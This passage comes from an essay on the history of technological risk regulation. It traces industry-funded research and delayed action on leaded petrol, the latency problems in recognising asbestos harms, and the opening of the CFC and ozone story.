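Henderson made the best forecast of the period. In a passage quoted in Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, he predicted that conditions would worsen so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government recognised the problem. But he had also made a serious mistake in the first days after the Bayway deaths, when he warned that a faulty car on Fifth Avenue could cause mania in passers-by. According to Kovarik's *The Ethyl conflict & the media*, he believed at the time that the public would be exposed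 to the undiluted additive, but the fuel diluted it about a thousand times. People who remembered that warning had some reason to discount the next one.

A draft resolution called for sales to stop until an expert committee had reported. Howard was inclined to agree that sales should stop, but objected "most strenuously" to the conference saying so. The final version instead praised the company's own decision to suspend sales. The suspension therefore remained voluntary, and the company could end it.

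### A study of 252 people

The committee had seven months. It examined 252 people, including garage hands, drivers and factory workers, and found some damage to red blood cells and slight storage of lead, but no obvious cases of poisoning. In January 1926 it concluded that there were "no good grounds" for a ban, provided that regulations controlled the fuel's distribution and use.

A sample of this size could not have ruled out widespread illness. Even if all 252 people had handled leaded fuel for years and none had fallen ill, the true rate could still have been about 1.2%, because at that rate a sample of 252 has a 5% chance of containing no cases. Burnham had estimated that the fuel would directly affect about 767,000 workers, so 1.2% would mean roughly 9,000 poisonings. The study also included only working adults, so it could not reveal any effect on children.

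The committee acknowledged most of these limits. It warned that wider use might create very different conditions and that longer exposure might lead to chronic disease, and it wrote that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse". A U.S. Public Health Service document shows that all seven members signed a request for public money to continue the work. One of them was David Edsall, the dean of Harvard Medical School, who had told the conference that a hazard was perfectly clear. Another, Charles-Edward Winslow of Yale, also wanted an intensive search for safer additives, but the published report omitted his proposal.

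The Public Health Service never did the research. It recommended a limit of 3 cubic centimetres of tetraethyl lead per gallon, the company agreed, and pressure for binding rules faded. For the next forty years, according to Needleman and Gee, the companies that made leaded petrol funded and carried out all the studies of it. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered a competitor to stop criticising the fuel, on the grounds that it was entirely safe.

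### The fuel the companies had already tested

The companies also misrepresented the alternatives. In April 1925 Midgley told chemists that tetraethyl lead was the only available material that could stop knock. But in October 1921 he had driven from Dayton to Indianapolis on petrol containing 30% alcohol, and told engineers there that alcohol had "tremendous advantages and minor disadvantages". A week before the conference, the Commerce Department printed a report showing that two dozen other industrial countries routinely used blends of alcohol and petrol.

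Alcohol did have drawbacks. It holds less energy than petrol, and an aircraft running on it alone might need a third more fuel, as Kovarik (1994) explains in *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead*. A blend needed 10–20% alcohol, whereas leaded petrol needed only a few grams of lead per gallon, and Midgley put the cost of alcohol made from farm waste at $2 a gallon. An honest comparison might have favoured lead on price, at least if it left out the damage to health. The public never got that comparison, because the people best placed to make it said that lead had no alternative.

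Once established, the Ethyl Corporation used its position against rivals. It refused to let dealers wholesale its additive if they cut prices or put alcohol in their other fuels. The government sued, and in 1940 the Supreme Court ordered the company to supply any customer who met minimum technical standards.

### How Robert Kehoe made lead look natural

Most of the industry's research came from Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist at the University of Cincinnati. He was also medical director of the Ethyl Corporation and ran a laboratory that Ethyl, DuPont and General Motors had paid to set up. He measured lead in men who handled tetraethyl lead and in men at the same plant who did not. He found it in both groups and concluded that lead was a normal part of the human body.

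A control group is supposed to show what people are like without the exposure, but Kehoe's controls breathed the same air as the men they were compared with. Suppose that a person who has never been exposed to industrial lead carries 1 unit, that general contamination raises everyone in the plant to 100, and that handling the additive adds another 20. Comparing 120 with 100 makes the work seem to raise a man's lead by a fifth, when he carries 120 times the natural amount.

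Critics had seen the problem in 1925, when Kehoe reported his guinea pig experiments to the conference. His untreated animals contained almost as much lead as the treated ones, because someone had stored used cans of the additive in the same room. Kehoe admitted this had ruined the comparison. He later looked for unexposed people in a farming village outside Mexico City, and found lead in the villagers too. But they cooked in lead-glazed pots and ate from lead-glazed plates, as Needleman (1998) points out in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*.

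Kehoe used these results to defend the product. He argued that absorbing lead was natural, that the body could get rid of it, and that it did no harm below a certain level in the blood. He put that level at 80 micrograms per decilitre for adults and thought the public was far below it. For decades, doctors used his figures to diagnose lead poisoning.

Kehoe may well have believed all this. He disclosed the contaminated guinea pigs himself, and a rival laboratory could easily have found his error, but none had funding. An industry can therefore delay knowledge for decades without anyone faking a result, by being the only one to pay for research.

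### Clair Patterson and Herbert Needleman

The challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology with no connection to the field. He was measuring lead in meteorites to work out the age of the Earth, but lead from the air, his equipment and even his hair kept contaminating his samples, so he built an ultra-clean laboratory. He then used his methods on fish from the deep Pacific, mummies from before the Iron Age, and Greenland ice, whose layers can be dated. His results showed that modern people carried far more lead than their distant ancestors. In 1998 Needleman put the increase at a hundredfold, and the later chapter by Needleman and Gee put it at about six hundredfold.

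Patterson's 1965 paper replaced the term "normal" with "typical", for the lead level most people have, and "natural", for the level they would have without pollution. Kehoe reviewed the paper and called Patterson "woefully ignorant", but recommended publication so that others could demolish the argument. Patterson later said that men from the Ethyl Corporation had tried to buy him with research money. His contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute ended soon afterwards, and trustees of his university pressed his department to dismiss him.

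The two men testified to the Senate a week apart in 1966. Kehoe said there was no evidence of danger and that he had more experience in the field than anyone else alive. Patterson said natural processes moved about 10,000 tons of lead a year, while industry released millions. When the National Academy of Sciences reviewed airborne lead a few years later, it left Patterson off the committee and asked a DuPont scientist to draft two important sections. Its 1972 report found no evidence that low levels were toxic.

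Patterson had shown that the lead was unnatural, but not that it harmed anyone at ordinary levels. To show harm, researchers had to compare children who had absorbed more lead with similar children who had absorbed less. Blood tests reveal only recent exposure, so Herbert Needleman, a psychiatrist, collected milk teeth, which store lead for years, from more than 2,000 schoolchildren. After he allowed for social class and other differences, the children with more lead scored lower on intelligence tests and did worse at school. His study, published in 1979, relied on public money, which the government had begun to provide on a significant scale only after 1970.

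The average gap was about 5 IQ points, which the industry called small. But across a population, a shift of that size roughly halves the number of exceptionally gifted children and doubles the number with severe disabilities. A scientist working with the lead industry accused Needleman of manipulating his data, and a law firm that represented the Ethyl Corporation later prompted a second inquiry. Both inquiries cleared him. Needleman wrote or co-wrote two of the histories used here, so they are partly a participant's account, but the company letters and contracts that Rosner and Markowitz found in archives support the same general story.

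### How lead came out of petrol

In the United States, the decisive pressure to remove lead from gasoline came from car makers. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required a 90% cut in three exhaust pollutants, and lead was not one of them. General Motors decided to meet the target with catalytic converters, which clean exhaust by passing it over platinum. Lead coats the platinum and ruins it. General Motors had invented the lead additive, but it had sold its share of the Ethyl Corporation in 1962 and now had a large interest in removing the additive.

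The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required petrol stations with enough customers to offer unleaded fuel for the new cars. Refiners went to court. In a ruling published by Justia, the judges described the refiners' motive as financial and observed that making unleaded petrol was neither difficult nor very expensive. The agency also ordered a gradual cut in the lead in all petrol on health grounds, because its medical staff feared that a catalytic converter without platinum might one day allow lead back into petrol. The industry ran a newspaper advertisement equating the removal of lead with pouring away a million barrels of oil a day, while the EPA estimated the figure at 30,000.

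The Ethyl Corporation sued over the health rule and at first won. In January 1975 a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the limits as arbitrary because it held that the agency had to show that lead from cars was a significant health hazard to much of the population, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975). The full court reversed the decision in 1976, half a century after Howard's speech. The law let the agency act on fuels that "will endanger" public health, and in the D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* the judges read this as permission to weigh a risk and prevent the harm before it happened, so critics no longer had to prove damage first.

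Lead use in petrol fell by half between 1976 and 1980, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%. In 1978, 1982 and 1985, the industry still tried to reverse the reductions, according to the Environmental Defense Fund (2011). By 1985 the EPA had an economic case as well as a medical one. *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985) compared the extra cost of refining with savings on medical care and car repairs. It found a net benefit of $700 million for 1985 alone, according to the Cry Wolf Project. An EPA review of fifteen of the agency's economic studies credits this one with the largest improvement, $6.7 billion in added net benefits, because it led to a much stricter rule.

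In March 1985 the agency cut the limit to 0.10 grams of lead per gallon. The average in 1973 had been 2.2 grams. GAO's *Air Pollution* (1986) records that the agency still allowed some lead because older engines seemed to need between 0.04 and 0.07 grams to avoid damage. A full ban for road vehicles followed in 1996. Other countries continued sales for longer, and Algeria, the last to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021, almost a century after Clark's warning.

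### Estimates of the damage

In 2022 the sociologist Michael McFarland and two colleagues estimated how many IQ points Americans had lost to lead exposure in childhood. They used national surveys, which have measured children's blood lead since 1976, and inferred levels for people born too early for the surveys from the amount of leaded petrol in use when they were small. They then applied published estimates of the IQ lost at each blood lead level. More than 170 million Americans alive in 2015, over half the population, had probably had blood lead above 5 micrograms per decilitre as young children. The researchers estimated a total loss of 824 million IQ points, which averaged 2.6 per person and nearly 6 per person among those born in the late 1960s.

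The exposure figures for older people are the least certain, because they assume that blood lead followed petrol sales before 1976 as it did later. Some of the lead came from paint, pipes and food cans. The IQ estimates come from observational studies that followed children over time, and poor children tend to have both more lead in their blood and other disadvantages. If the studies did not fully adjust for poverty, they overstate the effect of lead, and the total is too high in the same proportion. But the main study behind such estimates pooled seven groups of children in several countries, and found a loss of about 6 IQ points as blood lead rose from below 1 to 10 micrograms per decilitre.

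In 2024 the same three researchers extended the method to mental illness and attributed about 151 million cases of mental disorder among Americans to childhood lead exposure. That figure is less certain, because fewer long-term studies connect lead with mental illness than with IQ.

### Honest doubt and rival interests

Money does not explain every mistaken judgement in this history. Henry Vaughan, the health commissioner of Detroit, told the 1925 conference that his staff had interviewed 170 people who had handled the fuel or the additive for an average of 11 months. The staff found nothing worse than temporary burns and blotches. Vaughan admitted to wavering between the two sides, and deferred to the physiologists on long-term effects. Edsall had nothing obvious to gain from signing the 1926 report. In Britain, a government committee under Patrick Lawther could not reach clear conclusions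 about small amounts of lead as late as 1980, although several members later disowned its statement as too timid.

Hayhurst's motives are harder to judge. A week before the conference he wrote privately that he agreed with an official who wanted to keep lead away from the public, but feared that "human progress cannot go on under such restrictions". The company was paying him, but visible benefits can also persuade people who receive no share of the profits. Many people with no financial tie to the company held the same opinion, including the editors of the *New York Times*.

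Forgetting also played some part. According to Kovarik, none of the lawyers in the lead lawsuits that began in the 1970s knew about the dispute of the 1920s. When Chicago banned leaded petrol in 1984, the *New York Times* called the measure the first of its kind, although the paper had reported on New York's ban sixty years earlier. This looks like the inattention described in the first explanation, but the makers of leaded petrol contributed to it by paying for all the research on their product, which made it easier for people to stop worrying about it.

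The end of leaded petrol supports Olson's logic more clearly than it supports the view that science defeated industry. The commitment to unleaded fuel came between Patterson's 1965 paper and Needleman's 1979 paper, when car makers needed the fuel for catalytic converters. The Oxford Lead Symposium likewise identifies converters as the main political reason for removing lead in the United States. Health evidence had more influence on the pace of removal, because it justified cutting the lead in fuel for older cars, which had no converters to protect.

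Germany and Britain offer a rough comparison. Both decided in 1971 to reduce lead in petrol, after scientific advice and with little public pressure. Germany reached 0.15 grams per litre in 1976, while Britain was still postponing a limit of 0.40. Britain had the largest European factory making the additive, which the policy researcher Nigel Haigh thinks may explain the difference. British policy changed abruptly in 1983, after a campaign called CLEAR, backed by a millionaire, organised parents, doctors and trade unions. With an election near, the government accepted an official commission's call for unleaded petrol within half an hour of its publication. CLEAR's rich backer had paid for organising that millions of people, each with a small stake, would not have funded themselves.

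Britain still needed European agreement, which came because Germany now wanted converters to save its dying forests. If engineers had invented a converter that tolerated lead, as Haigh asks readers to imagine, the health campaigners would have had to win without help from the car makers or the foresters. They might still have succeeded, but probably later and with many more leaded cars already on the road.

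## Third explanation: harm becomes visible too late

Societies may restrain technologies late mainly because they learn of the harm late. Some harms take decades to appear, and by then a whole economy may rely on the technology that causes them. Asbestos, a group of fibrous minerals that resist fire and acid, is a better test of this idea than leaded petrol. Asbestos diseases appear roughly 10 to 40 years after exposure, whereas doctors already knew that lead was poisonous when leaded petrol went on sale.

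The historian of science David Collingridge gave the idea its best-known form, the Collingridge dilemma, which Parson restates in *Social Control of Technological Risks*. Early on, people know too little about a technology's harms to control it well, because the harms depend on which products engineers make and how people adjust to them. Experience eventually shows which controls would help, but by then many people have a stake in the technology and resist them. This resistance is much like the organised defence of leaded petrol. The third explanation adds a long early period in which nobody has the evidence, however honest they are.

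### How growth hides a delayed harm

Suppose use of a material doubles every 10 years and the disease it causes takes 40 years to appear. The cases doctors see today come from exposure 40 years ago, when use was one sixteenth of what it is now (four doublings, or 2⁴ = 16). If 100 people a year are now falling ill, and illness rises in proportion to use, today's use will eventually make 1,600 people a year ill.

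The running total is just as misleading. With steady doubling, only a sixteenth of all use so far took place more than 40 years ago, so fifteen sixteenths of the damage from past use is still to come. Even if a government banned the material today, yearly cases would keep rising for 40 years.

Real asbestos use grew almost as fast. *Worldwide Asbestos Supply and Consumption Trends from 1900 through 2003* (Virta, 2006) puts world production in 1910 at more than 109,000 tonnes, over three times the 1900 figure. Builders were buying the new asbestos-cement panels, and car makers wanted asbestos for brakes. By 1980 the world used about 4.7 million tonnes a year, so use had doubled about every 13 years on average. At that rate, if a disease takes 40 years to appear, current cases reflect use at about a ninth of its present level.

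### Warnings before 1930

Large-scale asbestos mining began in Canada in 1879. *Asbestos*, Gee and Greenberg's chapter in the European Environment Agency's 2001 collection, is the main source for the history of the warnings that followed. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of the first women to inspect British factories, reported the "evil effects" of asbestos dust. She wrote that the particles looked sharp and jagged under a microscope, like glass, and that they had proved harmful where they hung in the air of a workroom, "as might have been expected".

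In 1906 a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work. The same year Montague Murray, a London doctor, told a British inquiry into compensation for industrial disease that he had treated an asbestos worker for lung disease. The man had said that the other nine people in his workroom had died at about thirty. Nobody checked his story, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease.

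Insurers were more cautious. By 1918 companies in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers because of the "assumed injurious conditions in the industry", according to a report that year by F. L. Hoffman, cited by Gee and Greenberg. Insurers had to pay if a worker died early, so they had reason to act on a suspicion. Britain's factory inspectors had investigated asbestos in 1917 and decided they had too little evidence to act.

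Bartrip (1998) argues in *Too little, too late* that listing these warnings together makes early knowledge look firmer than it was. In 1899 the chief woman inspector's remarks on asbestos filled fewer than six lines of a 536-page report. *Dangerous Trades* (1902), a standard book on industrial disease, mentioned asbestos once in 891 pages. The British asbestos industry was also small, with 3,762 employees at the 1921 census. Bartrip finds no compelling medical evidence and no sustained call for rules before the late 1920s, and he thinks critics of the inspectors rely on hindsight.

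He is persuasive about what a busy official would have noticed, but a hazard can get little attention without being hard to find. Someone could have traced the nine dead workmates of Murray's patient. Deane had written that only reliable death statistics would be convincing proof, and that inspectors lacked the time and opportunity to collect them.

### The survey of 1928–29

In February 1928 officials learned of an asbestos worker in a Glasgow hospital whose lungs were badly scarred, although he did not have tuberculosis, the usual alternative explanation. The government's Factory Department asked Edward Merewether, one of its medical inspectors, to find out whether the case was a coincidence. *Report on Effects of Asbestos Dust on the Lungs and Dust Suppression* (Merewether and Price, 1930) describes his examination of 363 workers, 95 of whom (26%) had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs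 that gradually destroys healthy tissue.

| Years in the industry | Workers examined | Workers with asbestosis | Share of the workforce in several factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 89 | 0 | 62% |
| 5–9 | 141 | 36 (26%) | 26% |
| 10–14 | 84 | 27 (32%) | 7% |
| 15–19 | 28 | 15 (54%) | 3% |
| 20 or more | 21 | 17 (81%) | 2% |

Gee and Greenberg give the rate after 20 years as 66%, but in the original report that is the rate for workers in their forties. The rate for workers with long service was higher, at 17 out of 21 (about 81%).

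The last column helps explain how such a dangerous trade could seem fairly safe. Most workers were recent arrivals, and only about one in fifty had been in the trade for 20 years. Merewether had chosen long-serving people to examine, and he calculated that fewer than one in eight of the whole workforce had the disease. Even that estimate was probably too low, because with one exception he examined only people at work that day. Those who became too ill to work had left the industry, often with a disease that looked like tuberculosis.

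### The 1931 rules

The government then moved quickly. In 1931 Britain introduced the world's first rules on asbestos dust, along with medical checks and compensation. Manufacturers helped work out the dust controls, and Bartrip finds no evidence that they were reluctant to introduce them. Merewether expected that energetic action would greatly reduce the disease within about ten years.

But the standard behind the rules may have been too weak, and the disease's latency made this hard to notice. Merewether had found much less asbestosis among spinners, whose work was less dusty, and concluded that dust everywhere had to fall below the level those spinners had breathed. A committee of inspectors and manufacturers set its "dust datum" at the level produced by one kind of spinning in good conditions, and considered controls necessary only above it. Merewether's figures suggested that lighter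 dust mostly postponed the disease. The rate among spinners became high only after about 15 years, when it roughly matched the rate among workers in dustier jobs after five. Unless the committee's "good conditions" meant far cleaner air than those spinners had breathed, it was treating as safe a level of dust that still caused asbestosis, but more slowly.

The rules also covered only parts of the manufacturing process. They did not protect people who worked with the finished products, such as insulation fitters, who often faced greater risks. Between 1931 and 1968 the authorities brought only two prosecutions.

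### The latency lacuna

Each improvement in asbestos dust control gave people a new reason to believe that the danger was over. People who fall ill today breathed the dust of 20 to 40 years ago. If factories have become cleaner since then, these illnesses do not prove that today's air is harmful, and any illnesses it causes will take another 20 to 40 years to appear. Gee and Greenberg call this gap in knowledge the "latency lacuna".

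Suppose a factory halves its dust every 20 years and the disease takes 20 years to appear. In 1950 sick workers show that the dust of 1930 was dangerous, but the managers can truthfully reply that they have since halved it. In 1970 newly sick workers show that the dust of 1950 was dangerous too, and the managers can truthfully give the same reply. The dust may eventually fall to a safe level, but the managers never have evidence that the current level is safe.

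Murray had reasoned like this in 1906, when he told the inquiry that the disease was less likely than before because employers now took considerable trouble to control the dust. Fifty years later the same problem arose with cancer. Doctors had reported lung cancers in people with asbestosis since the mid-1930s, and Germany began to compensate such cases in 1943. In 1953 Turner Brothers, an asbestos manufacturer in Rochdale, asked the epidemiologist Richard Doll to study deaths among its workers. He followed 113 men who had spent at least 20 years in areas where they were likely to breathe the dust. *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer* reports his 1955 finding that 11 of the men had died of lung cancer, compared with 0.8 expected from the national death rate.

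The company's directors tried to suppress the study, much as the lead companies tried to control research on their product. But Doll's evidence also had a gap. Few men had worked only in the cleaner conditions for the 20 to 25 years that lung cancer takes to appear, so nobody could say how large the risk was in 1955. In 1964 researchers presented a later study of the same workforce at a New York conference, as support for the view that the special dangers of the job had possibly "been completely eliminated".

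Short studies can lead to the same mistake. *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States* describes a survey of four American naval shipyards during the Second World War that found only three cases of asbestosis among the men who insulated pipes, all in men who had breathed more dust than the recommended limit. The researchers concluded that the work was safe below that limit, although the great majority of the men had less than five years' exposure. Merewether had found no asbestosis in 89 workers with such short service, although four out of five long-serving workers in the same trade had it. The shipyard survey would therefore have found few cases even if the work was very dangerous.

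### The pensioners' party fallacy

One factory can be far more dangerous than another even though the pensioners of both look equally healthy. Suppose two factories each hire 100 people, and dust kills 10 at the first and 60 at the second before they retire. If the survivors are well, everyone at each factory's party for pensioners looks healthy. The second party is smaller, but a worker would need a list of everyone the factory had ever hired to understand why.

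Gee came across the fallacy in the 1980s, when he visited British asbestos plants as a union safety adviser. Deane had already answered it in 1898, when she wrote that every unhealthy industry has some "old workers" who have outlived their mates and appear to thrive on the job. But in 1952 the Turner Brothers company doctor, J. F. Knox, visited the Canadian mines and passed on assurances that many workers over 70 were still active and vigorous. Before Doll's study, three company investigations had found no evidence of lung cancer in its workers, and the company doctor admitted that his knowledge of statistics was "nil".

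Researchers with good records can correct this mistake almost at once by tracing all former employees and counting the dead. Even good records cannot close the latency lacuna, the gap in evidence that exists because people exposed to today's dust have not had time to fall ill. Gee and Greenberg therefore recommend treating current exposure to a cancer-causing substance as unsafe until good evidence shows otherwise. They accept that this would sometimes restrict a harmless product, but think the asbestos history justifies doing so.

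### A cancer nobody expected

Mesothelioma, a rare cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, is the best support for the third explanation. In 1955 a South African doctor named Sleggs noticed several cases in the asbestos-mining districts. He sent some to a pathologist, Wagner, and the two men toured the area and questioned the patients' families and colleagues. They found that 45 of 47 patients had been in contact with asbestos. Some had never worked with it but had played on waste dumps as children.

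A 1960 paper suggested that a few months of exposure to asbestos could be enough to cause mesothelioma. The cancer appeared about 40 years after exposure on average, so a typical case in 1955 came from exposure around 1915. World asbestos production in 1910 was only about 2% of what the world would use in 1980, so even a deadly substance would have caused few cases by the 1950s.

Independent studies had convinced most experts by 1964 that asbestos caused mesothelioma. After an American manufacturer refused him its records, Irving Selikoff used trade union records to find people who worked with asbestos products. He examined 392 workers with at least 20 years' exposure and found asbestosis in 339. Their lung cancer rate was seven times the normal rate, and several had mesothelioma. In London, Newhouse studied 76 mesothelioma cases from one hospital's records. More than half of the patients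 had worked with asbestos or lived with someone who did, and a third of the others had lived within half a mile of one asbestos factory.

### Parson's reply to the dilemma

Parson agrees that knowledge and control often conflict, but denies that a new technology must have unknown harms. New products use energy and release materials that scientists already understand. "Even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table", he writes. People can therefore predict a pollutant's effects before they have experience with the machine that emits it. He thinks most of the big successes in environmental and safety regulation over the previous forty years were of this kind. Campaigners for controls often failed in their first attempt or two, but succeeded more easily as use grew and control methods improved.

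Other technologies do not allow this kind of foresight. Operators of nuclear plants and airliners deal with uncertainty by building in extra protection. Parson thinks Collingridge's concern applies most strongly where a technology's effects depend on people's behaviour, as with smartphones and teenagers' social lives.

The history of asbestos supports both men. Doctors already knew that some industrial dusts scar the lungs, so asbestosis arose in a familiar way and did not surprise Deane. But the experts' more detailed knowledge may have misled them. Merewether and Price explain that researchers had traced lung scarring chiefly to free silica, a component of many kinds of rock. Asbestos contains silica only in chemical combination with metals, and industries with other dusts containing combined silica had not shown the same pattern of disease. The specialists looked at this chemistry and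 concentrated on other dusts, though Deane had expected harm from asbestos because of the shape of its particles.

Mesothelioma, on the other hand, was the kind of surprise that Parson expects to cause long delays. No regulator could have planned for it before 1960. But cutting dust to prevent asbestosis would also have cut exposure to a carcinogen. Regulators did not need to foresee every harm, because asbestosis alone was serious enough to justify strict control.

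### What ignorance cannot explain

The main objection to this explanation is that use of a technology can keep growing after its harm is known. By 1930 the British government knew that asbestos had scarred the lungs of most long-serving workers it had examined, so ignorance cannot explain why use kept growing for another four decades.

Officials believed that ventilation would solve the problem, and they had to wait years to find out whether it had. That is a reasonable defence of the decision in 1931, and perhaps of inaction over the following ten years, but it does not explain why they hardly ever prosecuted anyone, or why the rules did not protect insulation workers. Merewether had written that the only reliable test of the precautions would be statistics from regular medical examinations. The public record that Gee and Greenberg describe includes long periods when officials were confident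 without such a test for the people most at risk.

The defence is much weaker after 1964. American asbestos consumption peaked at 803,000 tonnes in 1973 (Flanagan, *Asbestos*, 2026). Virta estimates that about half of the asbestos produced between 1900 and 2003 came after 1976. Most of that total was therefore mined after experts had accepted that asbestos caused a fatal cancer. Britain updated its rules in 1969 but still didn't take cancer into account when setting the new dust limit.

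Latency may still have distorted people's judgement in these years, because they could know that a product kills without knowing how many people it would kill. In 1967 the medical journal *The Lancet* argued that asbestos "can save more lives than it can possibly endanger". Asbestos did make brakes safer, and according to a 1919 estimate, asbestos insulation could have prevented 95% of the 2,216 deaths in the world's theatre fires of the 1870s and 1880s. Deaths in fires were easy to count, but most of the people whom the asbestos of the 1960s would kill were still healthy. The journal greatly underestimated the deaths to come. Gee and Greenberg estimated in 2001 that asbestos would probably kill 250,000 to 400,000 people in the European Union over the following decades.

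A Dutch estimate roughly separates the damage caused by late knowledge from the damage caused by late action. The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. In a 1999 study for Greenpeace Netherlands, H. Heerings estimated that a ban in 1965 would have prevented 34,000 people from becoming victims and saved 41 billion guilders in building and compensation costs. The Dutch Ministry of Health and Social Security expected 52,600 victims and 67 billion guilders in costs between 1969 and 2030. On these figures, an immediate response to the mesothelioma evidence would still have left 18,600 victims, or 35% of the total, and the other 65% resulted from the 28-year delay.

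As a campaigning group, Greenpeace had a reason to prefer a large number. But even if the true number was only half as large, the delay after 1965 harmed 17,000 people in one small country. The harm to the remaining victims can't all be blamed on ignorance either, since stricter action against asbestosis in the 1930s might have protected some of them.

### The bans, and asbestos in 2026

British asbestos policy changed in the 1980s after the harm became visible to the public. In 1982 a two-hour television documentary followed Alice Jefferson, a 47-year-old who had developed mesothelioma after working for a few months at an asbestos plant in Yorkshire. Doll criticised the programme as unscientific and emotional. The government responded by adopting the recommendations a committee had made three years earlier, and tightened the dust limits again in 1984. By then, the research linking short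 exposure to mesothelioma was more than twenty years old.

France banned all forms of asbestos in 1997, with temporary exemptions where no safer substitute existed. Britain and the European Union adopted bans over the next two years, and member states had until 2005 to comply. Canada, a major producer, challenged the French ban at the World Trade Organization and lost.

The United States took longer. The EPA banned asbestos in 1989, but a federal appeals court overturned the ban in 1991 (Gelman 2026, *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*). In March 2024 the agency banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, or white asbestos, the only type still in significant commercial use. In 2025 it announced a review of the ban, but cancelled the review three weeks later (E&E News, *EPA upholds Biden-era asbestos ban*).

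On 19 November 2026 the court that had overturned the 1989 ban dismissed every challenge to the new one, in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (Engelhardt, 2026). The judges held that none of the challengers had shown standing, the legal right to bring the case, so they did not decide whether the ban was lawful. Chemical industry groups thought the ban went too far, while a union and several health groups thought it left too many people exposed. One firefighters' union pointed out that firefighters have twice the usual rate of mesothelioma. According to Gelman, the court dismissed its claim of increased risk as vague conjecture, because the harm was not "certainly impending". People who want protection before they fall ill may find that requirement very hard to meet when the disease takes decades to appear.

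Under the ban, the last American chlorine plants to use asbestos have until 2036 to stop, and one type of gasket for nuclear waste disposal remains legal until the end of 2037. American factories used only about 50 tonnes of raw asbestos in 2025, but Flanagan puts world consumption that year at 930,000 tonnes. That is less than half the total in 2000 but more than eight times world production in 1910. Russia was the largest producer, followed by China and Kazakhstan. Brazil mined about 150,000 tonnes, although its supreme court had ruled in 2017 that asbestos mining was unconstitutional and upheld the ruling in 2023. Much of the demand is for cement pipes and roofing in Asia. If the cancers take 20 to 40 years to develop, most of those caused by the asbestos used in 2025 will appear between 2045 and 2065, about a century and a half after Deane's report.

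## Fourth explanation: societies act when acting becomes cheap

The fourth explanation is that societies tolerate a suspected danger while restraint is expensive, and act once substitutes make it cheaper. This might explain why American asbestos use did not peak until 1973, which ignorance cannot explain. If this explanation is right, some of the delay that looks foolish in hindsight was a sensible response to high costs and weak evidence.

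The history of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) supports this explanation best. Chemists developed them in the 1920s to replace toxic or flammable refrigerants such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide. Manufacturers later used them in spray cans, foams, air conditioners and cleaning solvents. *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* (Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues, 2021) reports that the American CFC industry was worth $8 billion by the 1960s. Two chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. Governments signed a treaty to limit them 13 years later, in 1987, which was a short delay compared with those for lead and asbestos.

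### When waiting is reasonable

Suppose banning a useful chemical today would cost 100, and there is a 30% chance that a warning about the chemical is right. In ten years, research will have settled the question and better substitutes will have cut the cost of a ban to 30. A government that waits will pay nothing if the warning is wrong, and 30 plus the damage from ten more years of use if it is right. If that damage is 100, waiting costs 0.3 × (30 + 100) = 39 on average, compared with 100 for banning the chemical now. Waiting remains the better choice until the damage exceeds about 303, or three times the cost of an immediate ban.

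But a government can treat different uses differently. If people could give up the uses that cause half the damage at a cost of only 5, doing so now would prevent 0.3 × 50 = 15 of damage on average. The sensible policy in this example is to ban those uses now and wait on the rest.

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a broader case for tolerating uncertain dangers in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He argued that nobody can foresee all the consequences of a new product, so requiring a guarantee against error before any trial would stop people from discovering safer products as well as dangerous ones. The same product often brings both harm and benefit. Money spent on preventing imaginary dangers is also unavailable for real ones, and richer societies tend to be healthier. He therefore preferred to let people try things, then find and correct their mistakes, except where they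 could predict a danger well and already knew how to prevent it.

CFCs illustrate his point, because they made refrigerators much safer. A regulator in 1930 who required proof of safety would probably have tested them for flammability and toxicity, and approved them.

Trial and error works only if the errors are reversible and small enough for society to survive. The philosopher Robert Goodin, writing about nuclear power in 1980, added that people must be able to recognise an error soon after making it. People could not do this with asbestos, because the diseases it causes appear long after exposure. They were also slow to recognise the harm from CFCs, which was even harder to reverse.

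### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms (O₃). A thin layer of it in the stratosphere, the part of the atmosphere above most weather, absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer and cataracts. Almost nothing breaks down CFCs near the ground, so they slowly drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂). When the resulting chlorine monoxide meets a free oxygen atom, it releases the chlorine (ClO + O → Cl + O₂), which can then react with another ozone molecule, so a single chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

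The stability that made CFCs safe in a kitchen also makes the damage last. Willi and colleagues give CFC-12, a common refrigerant and propellant, an average atmospheric lifetime of 102 years. If all emissions stopped today, about 61% (e^(−50/102)) of the CFC-12 in the air would remain in fifty years. HCFC-22, a related refrigerant that mostly breaks down lower in the atmosphere, has a lifetime of about 12 years, so only 1.5% would remain. Old refrigerators and insulating foam also leak CFCs for decades after manufacture. A government that waited for proof could stop production quickly, but the damage would continue for decades.

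### Spray cans

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published their warning in June 1974, basing it on a chain of chemical reactions and a calculation, without any measurements of ozone loss. At a meeting of the American Chemical Society later that year, they called for a ban on CFCs in products such as hair spray and deodorant. A senior executive of DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, told a Senate panel that the hypothesis was "purely speculative". Industry representatives argued that another year's delay would do no harm.

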